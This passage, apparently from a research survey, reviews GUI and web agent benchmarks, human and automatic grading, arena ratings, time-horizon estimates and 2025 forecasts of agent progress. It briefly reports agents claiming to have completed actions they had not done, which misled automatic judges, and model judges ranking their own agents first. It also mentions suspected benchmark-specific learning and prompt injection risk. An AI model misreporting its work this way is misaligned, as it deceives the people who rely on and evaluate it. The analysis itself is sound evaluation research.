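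The results by task length are a better test because they come from one benchmark and one harness. If an agent has a constant risk of a fatal mistake per minute of human work, doubling a task's length squares the agent's chance of success. GPT-5.5 finished 24.0% of tasks under 45 minutes. Tasks of 90 to 137 minutes are at least twice as long, so a constant risk would have limited it to 5.8% of them ($0.24^2 \approx 0.058$), but it finished 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 also finished 16.7%, although a constant risk would have limited it to 4%.

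These are only four tasks out of 24 for each model, but the two results agree. Completion at first fell more slowly than it would with a constant error rate, then dropped sharply after about 137 minutes. This is partly because length isn't the only thing that makes a task hard. For example, a drifting pop-up can make an agent fail a task of any length. Of the tasks that people could do in under half an hour, 44.4% were hard for agents, meaning that five models completed less than 30% of the checkpoints on average.

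### Other tasks and other platforms

Agents' Last Exam is another benchmark of long professional tasks. Agents can use a command line, files and programming interfaces as well as a screen, and only 34% of the public tasks rely mainly on graphical software. The benchmark is therefore a better test of general ability on long tasks than of GUI skill.

On Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The three models rank in the same order on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, which slightly supports the ranking, although OpenAI reported both sets of scores. On the revised version, Agents' Last Exam V1.1, Snorkel AI's top three are Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9%, Qwen 4 at 46.7% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 45.9%. Because the versions differ, these lower scores don't mean that agents got worse.

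*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in November on six platforms, with 48 tasks on each platform and 12 more that combine a desktop computer with an Android phone. The tasks take people about 68 steps but only 201 seconds on average, so they are much closer in length to the tasks in the original OSWorld than to those in OSWorld 2.0. The agents worked from screenshots, and the human baseline came from people with basic computer skills who hadn't seen the tasks.

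| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
| Web | 76.9% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Desktop with phone | 83.3% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
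| Average of the seven rows | 77.3% | 68.5% | 66.1% | 58.6% |

People did about equally well on every platform. All three agents outperformed people on Linux but fell far behind them on Macs and iPhones. Shen and colleagues adjusted the tasks to need similar numbers of human steps on each platform, so the Apple tasks were probably not just longer. Both OSWorld benchmarks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, so scores on them probably overstate how well the same agents would do on other systems.

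The ranking at the top is less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 leads because the average gives the 12 desktop-and-phone tasks as much weight as 48 tasks on any other platform. If all 300 tasks count equally, GPT-6 Astra leads by 201 tasks to 200.

Some of the failures resemble those on OSWorld 2.0, even though the tasks are much shorter. One agent sent the same bank transfer twice. Another ended with five confirmed travel bookings, but it had made one of them twice and left out one that the task required.

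The weakest results are hard to reconcile with earlier scores. Alibaba reported 86.1% on OSWorld-Verified for Qwen3.8-Max, but it finished only 13.1% of OS-Omni on average and 6.3% of its Linux tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash finished 62.5% of the same Linux tasks. Such a large gap on a familiar operating system suggests that Qwen worked badly with this harness, or that it had learned the older benchmark's tasks without becoming nearly as good at general computer use.

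## Live websites, users' judgments and paid work

In April 2025, the best agent in a university test finished 61.3% of 300 everyday tasks on live websites. By August 2026, another agent had finished 97.7% on the same benchmark. People who set their own desktop tasks in 2025 judged the best agents correct about half the time. On long professional projects, the best scores were 2.5% in October 2025 and 12% on a different test in November 2026. Neither test is a good measure of GUI skill, because agents could do the work with code.

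### WebVoyager and its automatic judge

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, January 2024) introduced both an agent and a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo generate most of the tasks from examples, then checked that the websites contained the answers. One task is to find the price of two years of protection for a PlayStation 4 on Amazon. The researchers left out websites that require a login or show CAPTCHAs.

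The WebVoyager agent ran on GPT-4V, used screenshots marked with numbered boxes, and could take at most 15 steps per task. Human graders judged 59.1% of its runs successful. A version that used the accessibility tree instead of screenshots scored 40.1%.

Prices and flight times change, so only 22.3% of the tasks had stable answers that a script could check. Hongliang He and colleagues therefore tried GPT-4V as an automatic judge and gave it the task, the agent's answer and screenshots of the run. It agreed with people on 75.3% of runs when it saw only the last screenshot, and on 85.3% when it saw them all.

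Scores also depended on which model did the grading. He et al. built agents on GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and had each model grade all three agents. Every model ranked the agent built on itself first. GPT-4o gave its own agent 64.1%, while Claude 3 Opus gave the same agent 54.9%.

The WebVoyager agent succeeded on 30% of 50 live tasks from the SeeAct experiments, about half its rate on its own benchmark, which was already a hint that WebVoyager's own tasks were easy.

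### Why scores near 90% fell

By early 2025, OpenAI and the makers of the web agent Browser Use had reported scores close to 90% on WebVoyager. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built a harder test, Online-Mind2Web, and had people grade six agents on it. Operator finished 61.3% of the tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished 56.3%. The other four, including Browser Use, finished between 28.0% and 30.7%. The best of those four was SeeAct, which was more than a year old. (SeeAct came from Ohio State University, as did several of the people running this test.)

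Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 websites. Xue and colleagues took most of them from the original Mind2Web, a 2023 test that uses stored web pages. When they checked 650 of the original tasks, 47% were no longer valid or had an outdated recorded solution. They wrote 75 new tasks and removed any that were ambiguous or that CAPTCHAs would block.

A very simple agent, built to test how much browsing WebVoyager required, wrote one Google query, opened a result and looked for the answer on that page. It completed 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web and 3% of the hard tasks in that sample.

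WebVoyager's automatic judge also overrated agents. It read the agent's final answer, and agents sometimes claimed to have done things they hadn't. Xue and colleagues ran this kind of judge on newer agents, using GPT-4o. It agreed with people on 73.9% of runs on average, compared with the 85.3% that He and colleagues had found for their own agent. Operator's runs often exceeded 100 screenshots, too many for the judge to handle well.

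Part of the fall probably comes from a change in the rules. Xue and colleagues wanted to test navigation, so they started each agent on the right website and told it not to use Google Search, a shortcut that was one of the WebVoyager agent's standard actions. But the rule change can't easily explain a drop as large as Browser Use's, from near 90% to 30%.

The drop for Operator was smaller. It finished 83.1% of the easy tasks, which a person could do in five steps or fewer. Its errors were mostly mundane, and in 57.7% of them it had set a filter or sorting option wrongly or not at all, for example by entering the wrong price range. Operator was also slow, taking 2.6 times as many steps as a person on tasks it completed and up to 44 minutes on some difficult tasks.

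Xue and colleagues also built a stricter automatic judge, WebJudge. It lists the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots, and uses them with the record of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. It does not use the agent's final answer. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the underlying model, its verdicts matched human judgments on 85.7% of runs, and its success rates differed from the human-judged rates by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

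### The same benchmark in 2026

Later agents scored far higher on Online-Mind2Web. The first two rows below come from Xue and colleagues. The next two come from Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* page, which repeats figures reported by Yutori, the maker of Navigator. The last two come from Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation*.

| Agent | Human grading | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% |
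| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Navigator n1.5 | 97.3% | — |
| Hark Handoff | 97.7% | — |

The measured gain from Operator to the first Navigator depends on the grader. The score rose by 17 points when people graded the runs but by six when WebJudge did, although the two had nearly agreed about Operator. WebJudge may be missing successes, since Xue and colleagues found that the o4-mini version rejected many correct runs on other benchmarks. Its strictness also depends on the model it uses, and with GPT-4o it gave Operator 71.8%. Steel.dev doesn't specify the grading model for the later scores.

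Different people probably also graded the 2025 and 2026 runs. Careerflow became the benchmark's official human grader on 1 July 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web*. Careerflow does evaluation and data work for AI developers, so it is less independent than a university team, though that doesn't mean its grades are wrong.

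Hark's score corresponds to 293 of 300 tasks, and all seven failures were on medium-length tasks. With so few failures left, the benchmark is saturated. It has no human baseline, so the score can't show whether the agent is better than a person.

Researchers at Princeton ran a more controlled comparison, with 12 models and two harnesses, for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). The best result was 42.3%, for GPT-5 in SeeAct. SeeAct had scored 30.7% with an older model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% in Browser Use and 36.7% in SeeAct, but the whole Browser Use run cost $1,577, more than six times the $246 for SeeAct. Princeton has since paused adding models, according to its *Online Mind2Web* page, and there is no comparable outside run of the 2026 agents.

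None of these tests on live websites covers much of what people do while logged in. MyPCBench is meant to fill that gap with a simulated computer that contains an invented user's history and logged-in accounts. Yutori lists a best score of 62.0% on MyPCBench's 184 tasks as of July 2026. That score was reported by the benchmark's makers or the agent's developer, not by an outside tester. The agents differ from those tested on live websites, so the score is only weak evidence that personal accounts are harder than public websites.

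### Two anonymous agents and a vote

In Computer Agent Arena, users choose the tasks. The user picks Windows or Ubuntu, sets up a cloud computer with files or open websites, and types a request. Two agents attempt it at the same time on identical machines. The user watches both recordings without knowing which agent is which, marks each result correct or incorrect, and votes for one agent or a tie.

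Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Agent Arena*, turned the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking from paired contests. Each agent $i$ has a strength $\beta_i$, and the model assumes that it beats agent $j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}$$

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, counting a tie as half a win. The researchers then convert each strength to the kind of scale used for chess players:

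$$R_i = 1000 + 400\log_{10}\left(e^{\beta_i}\right)$$

Only differences between ratings are meaningful. Claude Sonnet 4's rating of 1167 is 103 points above Operator's, which implies that users would prefer Claude about 64% of the time.

Wang and colleagues collected 3,418 votes and kept 2,201 after removing duplicates, off-topic requests and agents that almost never succeeded. The votes came from 1,058 people, including 821 paid participants. The table shows the eight highest-rated of the 12 agents.

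| Agent | Rating | Votes | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 416 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 507 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 533 | 49.9% |
| Operator | 1064 | 511 | 37.4% |
| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 110 | 41.8% |
| OpenCUA | 1023 | 109 | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1023 | 425 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1002 | 108 | 34.3% |

Wang and colleagues report "striking ranking reversals" compared with fixed benchmarks, but the order agrees with OSWorld better than that suggests. Their chart compares five agents on both. OSWorld puts Claude Sonnet 4 first, followed by UI-TARS-1.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Operator and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Going by the ratings above, the only difference is that UI-TARS-1.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swap places. (The chart itself puts Operator ahead of UI-TARS-1.5 in the arena, which contradicts the ratings.)

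CoAct-1 is the better example of a reversal. It scored about 60% on OSWorld-Verified, well above any single model at the time, but arena users judged only 41.8% of its runs correct. CoAct-1 can write code and call other tools, which helped it with technical requests. On general requests it often chose the wrong tool, and users couldn't tell what had gone wrong because the errors didn't show up in the recording. The gap between the two scores is larger than the margin of error, which is about nine points for 110 votes.

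Wang and colleagues sorted 1,000 requests by whether they resembled OSWorld tasks, and found that UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the ones that resembled them. This fits the suspicion, raised by results on newer benchmarks, that some models have learned OSWorld-style tasks in particular.

Users mostly preferred the agent that completed the task. When both agents succeeded, users didn't consistently prefer the faster one or the one that took fewer steps. OSWorld doesn't reward agents for asking sensible questions, but agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. The questions probably helped because the requests averaged only about 17 words and often left out details.

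A smaller study gives a similar impression. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people try typical tasks with Operator and Manus, another commercial agent. Participants were generally impressed, but the agents' abilities often didn't match what people expected, and the agents were poor at judging what they needed from the user.

### What people use agents for

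Usage studies have so far shown who uses agents and for what, but not how often the agents succeed. The most relevant to GUI work is Perplexity's study of Comet, its web browser with a built-in agent. According to the summary in *How are AI agents used?* (2026), people used the Comet agent mostly in knowledge-intensive occupations, and use was higher in countries with higher GDP per person. The same paper reports that there is little evidence on which environments agents can access. Without that evidence, researchers can't tell how much of a rise in agent use is work done through screens and how much is work done through direct connections to software.

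OpenAI's study of Codex, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), covers individual users, organisations and OpenAI's own staff. Codex began as a coding agent, so most of the work studied probably isn't GUI work. OpenAI also warns that its staff are unrepresentative because they know the models well, have no usage limits and often work on the systems.

### Paid projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on freelance platforms. The projects included game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

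Each agent received the client's brief and files. Trained reviewers then compared its result with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried checklists of requirements, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. In October 2025, reviewers accepted 2.5% of the best agent's projects, or about six.

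The best OSWorld score for a single model at that time was 61.4%. The two figures are compatible because OSWorld's tasks are far shorter than these projects. The index also isn't strictly a GUI test, because Mazeika and colleagues let agents produce the files by any method, while a person would design a building in graphical software. A failure could reflect poor use of the software, poor design sense or a misunderstanding of the brief.

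They also had people choose the better of two agents' results, even when neither was acceptable. Newer agents tended to win, an improvement that the 2.5% didn't show. That figure is now a year old and predates all 2026 models.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, published GDPx on 2 November 2026. The benchmark has long assignments in 11 fields, with a default limit of eight hours per task. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance assignment in which the agent works on an $880 million purchase of a majority stake in a snack company and has to find the facts among about 2,000 files.

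Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* ("The best AI agent failed to pass 12% in a new test"). Several details affect how to read those scores:

- Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini scored above zero in finance. All fields have equal weight, so Claude averaged about 14.7% on the other nine.
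- Safety filters lowered the scores of Claude and GPT-6 Astra. Without cybersecurity, biology and alignment (tests of whether models follow the rules they are given), Astra comes first.
- Some fields give partial credit, as Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains. The 12% is therefore not exactly the share of tasks finished.
- Fourteen companies that sell training data to AI developers wrote the tasks. They have a commercial interest in showing where models still fall short.

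GDPx mostly tests work that doesn't depend on a GUI. The three leading models ran in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Antigravity, all of which can work directly with files and code. The results are better evidence of how well agents find information and sustain a long job than of how well they use a GUI. Agents also struggled with both of those tasks on OSWorld 2.0.

How a task is presented can matter more than its subject. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% in April 2026 on GDPval, OpenAI's earlier test of professional work, according to Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro*. GDPval puts everything the model needs in the prompt, whereas a GDPx agent has to find it. The tests also use different tasks and scoring, so the gap between their scores doesn't isolate the effect of having to find information.

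### How the pace compares

Progress on live websites was at least as fast as on OSWorld. The best human-graded score on Online-Mind2Web rose from 61.3% to 97.7% in about 16 months, or 2.3 points a month. OSWorld scores rose by about 2.8 points a month, but from a lower start. In log-odds, which allow for the 100% ceiling, the Online-Mind2Web score rose by about 0.20 a month, compared with 0.14 on OSWorld. That comparison is fragile, because five more failures in the 2026 run would cut the Online-Mind2Web rate to 0.17, and the change of graders could matter more.

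Three Claude models allow a rough comparison over a shorter period. The OSWorld scores below all come from runs with up to 50 steps.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 22.0% (original version) | 35.8% | 43.9% |
| Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues | 29.0% | 56.3% | — |
| Online-Mind2Web, Princeton, in Browser Use | — | 38.3% | 40.0% |
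| Users' own tasks in the arena | 35.8% | 52.3% | 52.0% |

From the first model to the second, every available score rose by more than 13 points. From the second to the third, the OSWorld score rose by eight points, while the live-website score rose by less than two and arena users saw no improvement in correctness. Benchmark gains may have begun to exceed gains in ordinary use, but each score has a margin of error of roughly five points, so the true gains could have been similar.

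Benchmarks of paid work have no comparable record of scores over time. The 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index and the 12% on GDPx come from different tasks and scoring rules, so the difference between them doesn't measure how fast agents have improved.

### Which tasks people hand over

All three Claude models did better on arena users' requests than on OSWorld. One likely reason is that people choose what to ask. A person who has seen an agent fail at spreadsheets will ask it to do something else, so its success rate in use overstates how well it would do on all of that person's work. Arena users, though, had less reason to be careful than people using their own accounts, since a mistake on a cloud computer would not harm them, and some may have set difficult tasks to see what would happen. Another possible reason for the higher scores is that users were more lenient than OSWorld's checkers.

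Hostile instructions hidden in a web page (prompt injection) make it risky to let an agent act freely in a logged-in account, so companies have built safeguards such as confirmation steps into their products. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 is more resistant to such attacks than Opus 5, according to Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model*. The newer model may still be vulnerable to them.

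Selection can also hide progress. Suppose that an agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and its users know this, so 80% of what they give it is easy. Its success rate in use is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$$

The next version succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. Users notice and start giving it equal numbers of each, and the rate becomes

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.725$$

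The agent has improved at both kinds of task, but its success rate in use has fallen from 76% to 72.5%. A company could detect the improvement by running the old and new versions on the same requests, much as the arena does with each pair of agents.

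## Trend estimates and forecasts

Live use doesn't produce comparable scores over time, so forecasts of agent progress have mostly relied on benchmarks. One approach converts scores into the length of task an agent can handle, measured by the time a human would need. A rough calculation of this kind gives about 17 to 20 minutes of computer work for the best agents in May 2026, up from about 16 seconds in April 2024. Other forecasters predicted OSWorld scores directly, and several came close. It is much less certain that agents in general are improving as fast as their scores on these tests.

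### How a time horizon works

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes progress in terms of time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, and the length is the time a skilled person would need. METR assumes that success falls with task length along an S-shaped curve:

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\log_2(h/t)}}$$

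Here $P(t)$ is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and the time horizon $h$ is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success by $e^\beta$, which is about 1.8 for METR's usual slope of $\beta = 0.6$.

For an agent with a horizon of eight minutes and a slope of 0.6, the curve gives an 86% chance of completing a one-minute task, 65% for a four-minute task, 35% for a 16-minute task and 14% for a task of just over an hour. Researchers normally work in the other direction: they record which tasks a model completes, fit the curve to the results, and read off the task length at which it crosses 50%.

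A horizon of eight minutes refers to tasks that take a person eight minutes. The agent may finish such a task in one minute or take half an hour.

### GUI tasks beside software tasks in 2025

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, including OSWorld and WebArena. In software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons on OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind those domains.

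Not every field moved that fast. METR estimated that the horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

Poor clicking was one possible reason for the short GUI horizons. Xie and colleagues had found it in most of OSWorld's failed runs. METR pointed out that it might not explain the short horizon on WebArena, where the agents read the page's underlying structure instead of finding a point on the screen to click.

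METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, and a single percentage can't determine both the horizon and the slope. It therefore assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its software tasks, and searched for the horizon that would produce the observed score. It also divided the human times by the students' 72.36% success rate to account for their failures, which raised the median from about 112 seconds to roughly 155.

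METR tested the shortcut on benchmarks where it had more detailed results. On METR's own software tasks, the shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the full method, and usually within 25%. It overstated how fast horizons grew on LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and GPQA (science questions), and may have done the same on OSWorld. METR considers any single benchmark's result noisy and the OSWorld figure especially uncertain. It lists getting task-by-task results from OSWorld and WebArena among useful future experiments.

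The method also fails when length has little to do with difficulty. On questions about videos, models did almost as well with long videos as with short ones, so METR left those benchmarks out of its main analysis. The falling completion rates on OSWorld 2.0 suggest that length does matter for GUI tasks.

### A rough update for 2026

No later estimate of GUI horizons seems to have appeared, but METR's curve can turn the newer scores into rough ones. If every task in a benchmark took a person the same time $t$, a score $s$ would imply a horizon of

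$$h=t\times 2^{L/\beta},\qquad L=\ln\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)$$

The table uses task lengths of 155 seconds for OSWorld and 1.6 hours for OSWorld 2.0, with a slope of 0.6. Real tasks vary in length, so these values only illustrate scale and do not replace METR's figures.

| Model | OSWorld score | Implied horizon | OSWorld 2.0 tasks finished | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 12.24% | 16 seconds | — | — |
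| Operator's model, January 2025 | 38.1% | 1.5 minutes | — | — |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 61.4% | 4.4 minutes | — | — |
| MiniMax M3, 2026 | 75.2% | 9 minutes | 4.6% | 3 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 83.4% | 17 minutes | 20.6% | 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 83.4% | 17 minutes | 31.4% or 44.3% | 39 or 74 minutes |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.8, the implied horizon on OSWorld doubled about every 4.3 months. For software tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days (about 6.5 months) since 2019 and 89 days (about 3 months) since 2024. GUI agents therefore seem to have improved at a broadly similar pace to agents on software tasks, as they also did in METR's earlier comparison.

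The estimate of a doubling about every four months depends heavily on the assumed slope. The same OSWorld scores would give a doubling every two months with a slope of 0.3 and every eight and a half months with a slope of 1.2. Nobody has measured the slope for these agents, so the estimate is much less certain than the scores behind it.

OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0 yield similar horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.8, even though the tasks in one take people about 37 times as long as those in the other. Claude Opus 5 looks no better than Opus 4.8 on OSWorld, but its estimated horizon on OSWorld 2.0 is two to four times as long. A trend based on OSWorld alone would show progress stopping in the summer of 2026, when scores were close to the test's ceiling.

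MiniMax M3, by contrast, finished less than 5% of OSWorld 2.0, although its OSWorld score predicts about 12%. This is another reason to suspect that the model learned OSWorld-style tasks better than it learned to use a computer.

Even the agreement about Opus 4.8 is weaker than it looks, because the 50% point is extrapolated from a curve. None of the four models with published results by task length finished half the OSWorld 2.0 tasks in any length group, including tasks under 45 minutes. No agent has completed half of a set of 20-minute GUI tasks in any test.

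### The gap with software, and what a horizon leaves out

Time horizons remain far longer for software tasks than for GUI tasks. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a software horizon of at least 16 hours. Claude Mythos Preview's 85.4% on OSWorld implies a GUI horizon of about 20 minutes, roughly a fiftieth as long. METR found a similar gap in 2025, but both horizons are now hard to measure because OSWorld is nearly saturated and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

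METR also warns against treating a horizon as a measure of the jobs a model could do. The human completion times it uses are closer to a new hire's or an outside contractor's than to an experienced employee's. Someone who has reconciled the same accounts every month for five years may need ten minutes for a task that takes a newcomer an hour. An agent with a one-hour horizon might therefore fail half of the tasks that take the experienced person ten minutes.

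A 50% success rate is also a low standard for high-stakes tasks. Someone deciding whether to give an agent control of a bank account will care more about the length of task it can complete 99% of the time. Epoch AI points out that horizons depend strongly on the reliability required. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, an agent that completes half of 20-minute tasks would complete 80% of four-minute tasks and 99% of tasks that take about six seconds. The six-second figure shouldn't be taken literally, because it is far from the middle of the curve.

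### Forecasts made in 2025

Forecasts of OSWorld scores are easier to check, because each has a number and a date. The table compares them with the best scores at the time, including those from agent frameworks.

| Forecast | Made | Target date | Predicted | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, median | Around the end of 2024 | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Metaculus, median | June 2025 | End of 2025 | 72.3% | 72.6% |
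| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Mid-2025, meaning the end of August | 65% | 60.8% |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Early 2026, read here as the end of April | 80% | 80.4% |

AI Digest, which publishes explainers and forecasts on AI progress, ran a forecasting survey of 421 people. Most were early in their careers, and many expected very capable AI soon. The best OSWorld score was 24.5% when the survey began. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, found that 85.8% of the participants' 80% confidence ranges for OSWorld contained the actual score, so as a group they had judged their uncertainty well.

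People with high forecasts tended to see OSWorld as an engineering problem that money and effort would solve. Those with low forecasts thought it required better vision than the models had. Epoch AI considers the second argument overstated, since agents can do much of OSWorld with code instead of reading the screen and clicking. For the same reason, agents could reach the scores in the high forecasts without being as good at using graphical interfaces as those scores suggest.

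How far the survey's median forecast fell short depends on which result counts. Epoch AI first gave the outcome as 66.3%, which matches the score of Claude Opus 4.5 working alone. It later corrected this to 72.6%, which matches the score of Agent S3 making ten attempts at each task. The median was about six points below the first figure and nearly 13 below the second.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, were closer. In June 2025, the median forecast for the Metaculus question *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 72.3%, with half the forecasts' weight between 62.9% and 82.3%. Metaculus later showed 71.9%. Only 11 or 12 people took part, and their forecast was easier than the survey's because they had seen Operator's score and several months of later results.

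### AI 2027's schedule

AI 2027, published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues on 3 April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research by 2027. It forecast an OSWorld score of 65% by mid-2025, up from the record at the time, the 38% scored by Operator's model. In a footnote, it forecast 80% for the leading company's model released in early 2026.

Two readers checked the first forecast and reached opposite conclusions. In mid-July, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) put the best score at 45.2% and suggested that the whole timetable might need to be twice as long. An AI 2027 co-author replied that "mid-2025" had meant the end of August. Another commenter thought OSWorld scores might stop rising at around 70% because so many of its tasks relied on websites that change.

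In early October, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged that the forecast had come true a few weeks late. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached about 62% on 29 September, and Agent S3 had reached 70% with GPT-5 on 3 October. The assessment did not mention CoACT-1, a framework that had already scored 60.8% on 4 August.

The two assessments were made less than three months apart. Scores jump when companies release models, so a forecast looks less accurate when checked just before a release than just after. Scores also passed the commenter's 70% ceiling after the benchmark's makers repaired its tasks and agents continued to improve.

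Commenters also disagreed about whether scores on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, should count for a forecast about the original. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about eight points higher on OSWorld-Verified than on the original, but OpenAI's agent scored lower, so neither version looks consistently easier.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses such misses as a speed. A forecast that comes true on time has a pace of 1, and one that takes twice as long has a pace of 0.5. The organisation found a pace of about 0.65 across AI 2027's numerical predictions, which include coding scores, company revenue and computing power.

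Progress on OSWorld was faster than that average. AI 2027 predicted a score of 65% after 150 days, and Agent S3 passed that score after 183 days, or 0.82 times the predicted pace. AI 2027 also predicted 80% by "early 2026", which is 392 days if that period ended in April. Holo3 reached 80.4% after 382 days, or 1.03 times the predicted pace, but its margin over 80% was well within the variation between its runs. Holo3 also came from outside the largest companies, whereas the scenario had the leading company reach 80% first. Anthropic had nearly reached 80% by then, with a published score of 79.6% for Claude Mythos Preview.

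The scenario was also right about adoption, which no benchmark measures. It predicted that computer-use agents would struggle to find many users in 2025, and AI Futures Project judged that they had.

Forecasters have shown less interest in GUI agents since then. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers AI research, company valuations, hiring and infrastructure, but not GUI benchmark scores. AI Digest has run another survey for 2026, but its results will not be available until the year ends.

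### Does GUI progress predict progress in agents generally?

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which announced the 2026 survey, noted that half the participants in the 2025 survey had expected human-level AI by 2030, and that they had been about right on benchmarks. It said this would "naively" suggest that AI was on track for 2030.

The survey's results give a reason for doubt. Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Some people who expect it later think the scores will rise just as fast but matter less. Participants also underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern about AI, so their accuracy on benchmarks didn't extend to revenue or public opinion.

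The rise in OSWorld scores supports conclusions about agents in general only if the scores reflect real ability with computers, that ability carries over to longer and messier work, and the causes of the rise continue.

The first premise is partly true. Newer models beat older ones on fresh tasks in the same harness, and changes to the benchmark can't explain that gain. But an automated checker can pass work that a person would send back. METR (2025) studied 18 real programming tasks from two large projects and found that agents often wrote code that worked but wasn't ready to use, because it lacked tests, was poorly formatted or was low quality. The equivalent in an office is a spreadsheet with the right totals that nobody else can follow. METR also expects benchmark tasks to be easier than real work in the same field, because tasks that are inexpensive to run and score are also useful for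 training.

The optimistic case is somewhat persuasive on the second premise. Ari Weinstein and James Sun, OpenAI's product leads for computer use, made it in a podcast interview, which Z Potentials published in Chinese in November as *深度｜a16z对谈OpenAI产品负责人* (2026). They argue that agents can use the screen to connect to any software, and that more complicated jobs are more likely to require this at some point. Companies still rely on 15- or 20-year-old programs that agents can't access any other way. Much American accounting software, for example, has no quick way to export its data, so an agent has to read the books on screen.

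If they are right, GUI skill could matter more than GUI benchmark scores indicate. A model that can program for hours but can't use an old purchasing system may be stuck at one step of a job. A modest improvement at that step would then let it finish the job.

According to Z Potentials' summary, Weinstein and Sun also think that since GPT-6 Astra an agent can do anything a person can do on a computer. Weinstein said that OpenAI's product was already faster than an ordinary user and close to being faster than an expert. These are a company's claims about its own product, and the first is hard to reconcile with tests in which Astra finished a third of short iPhone tasks and met fewer than three quarters of the checkpoints on OSWorld 2.0's offline tasks.

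Weinstein was more careful about reliability. He compared Astra's advantage over earlier models to the difference between 97% and 99%, using the numbers to illustrate his personal impression, not to report a test result. That difference would still be large, because failures would fall from three in 100 to one in 100. On METR's curve, this takes almost two doublings of the horizon, or about eight months at OSWorld's pace. The change would barely affect an average score, but users would probably notice it.

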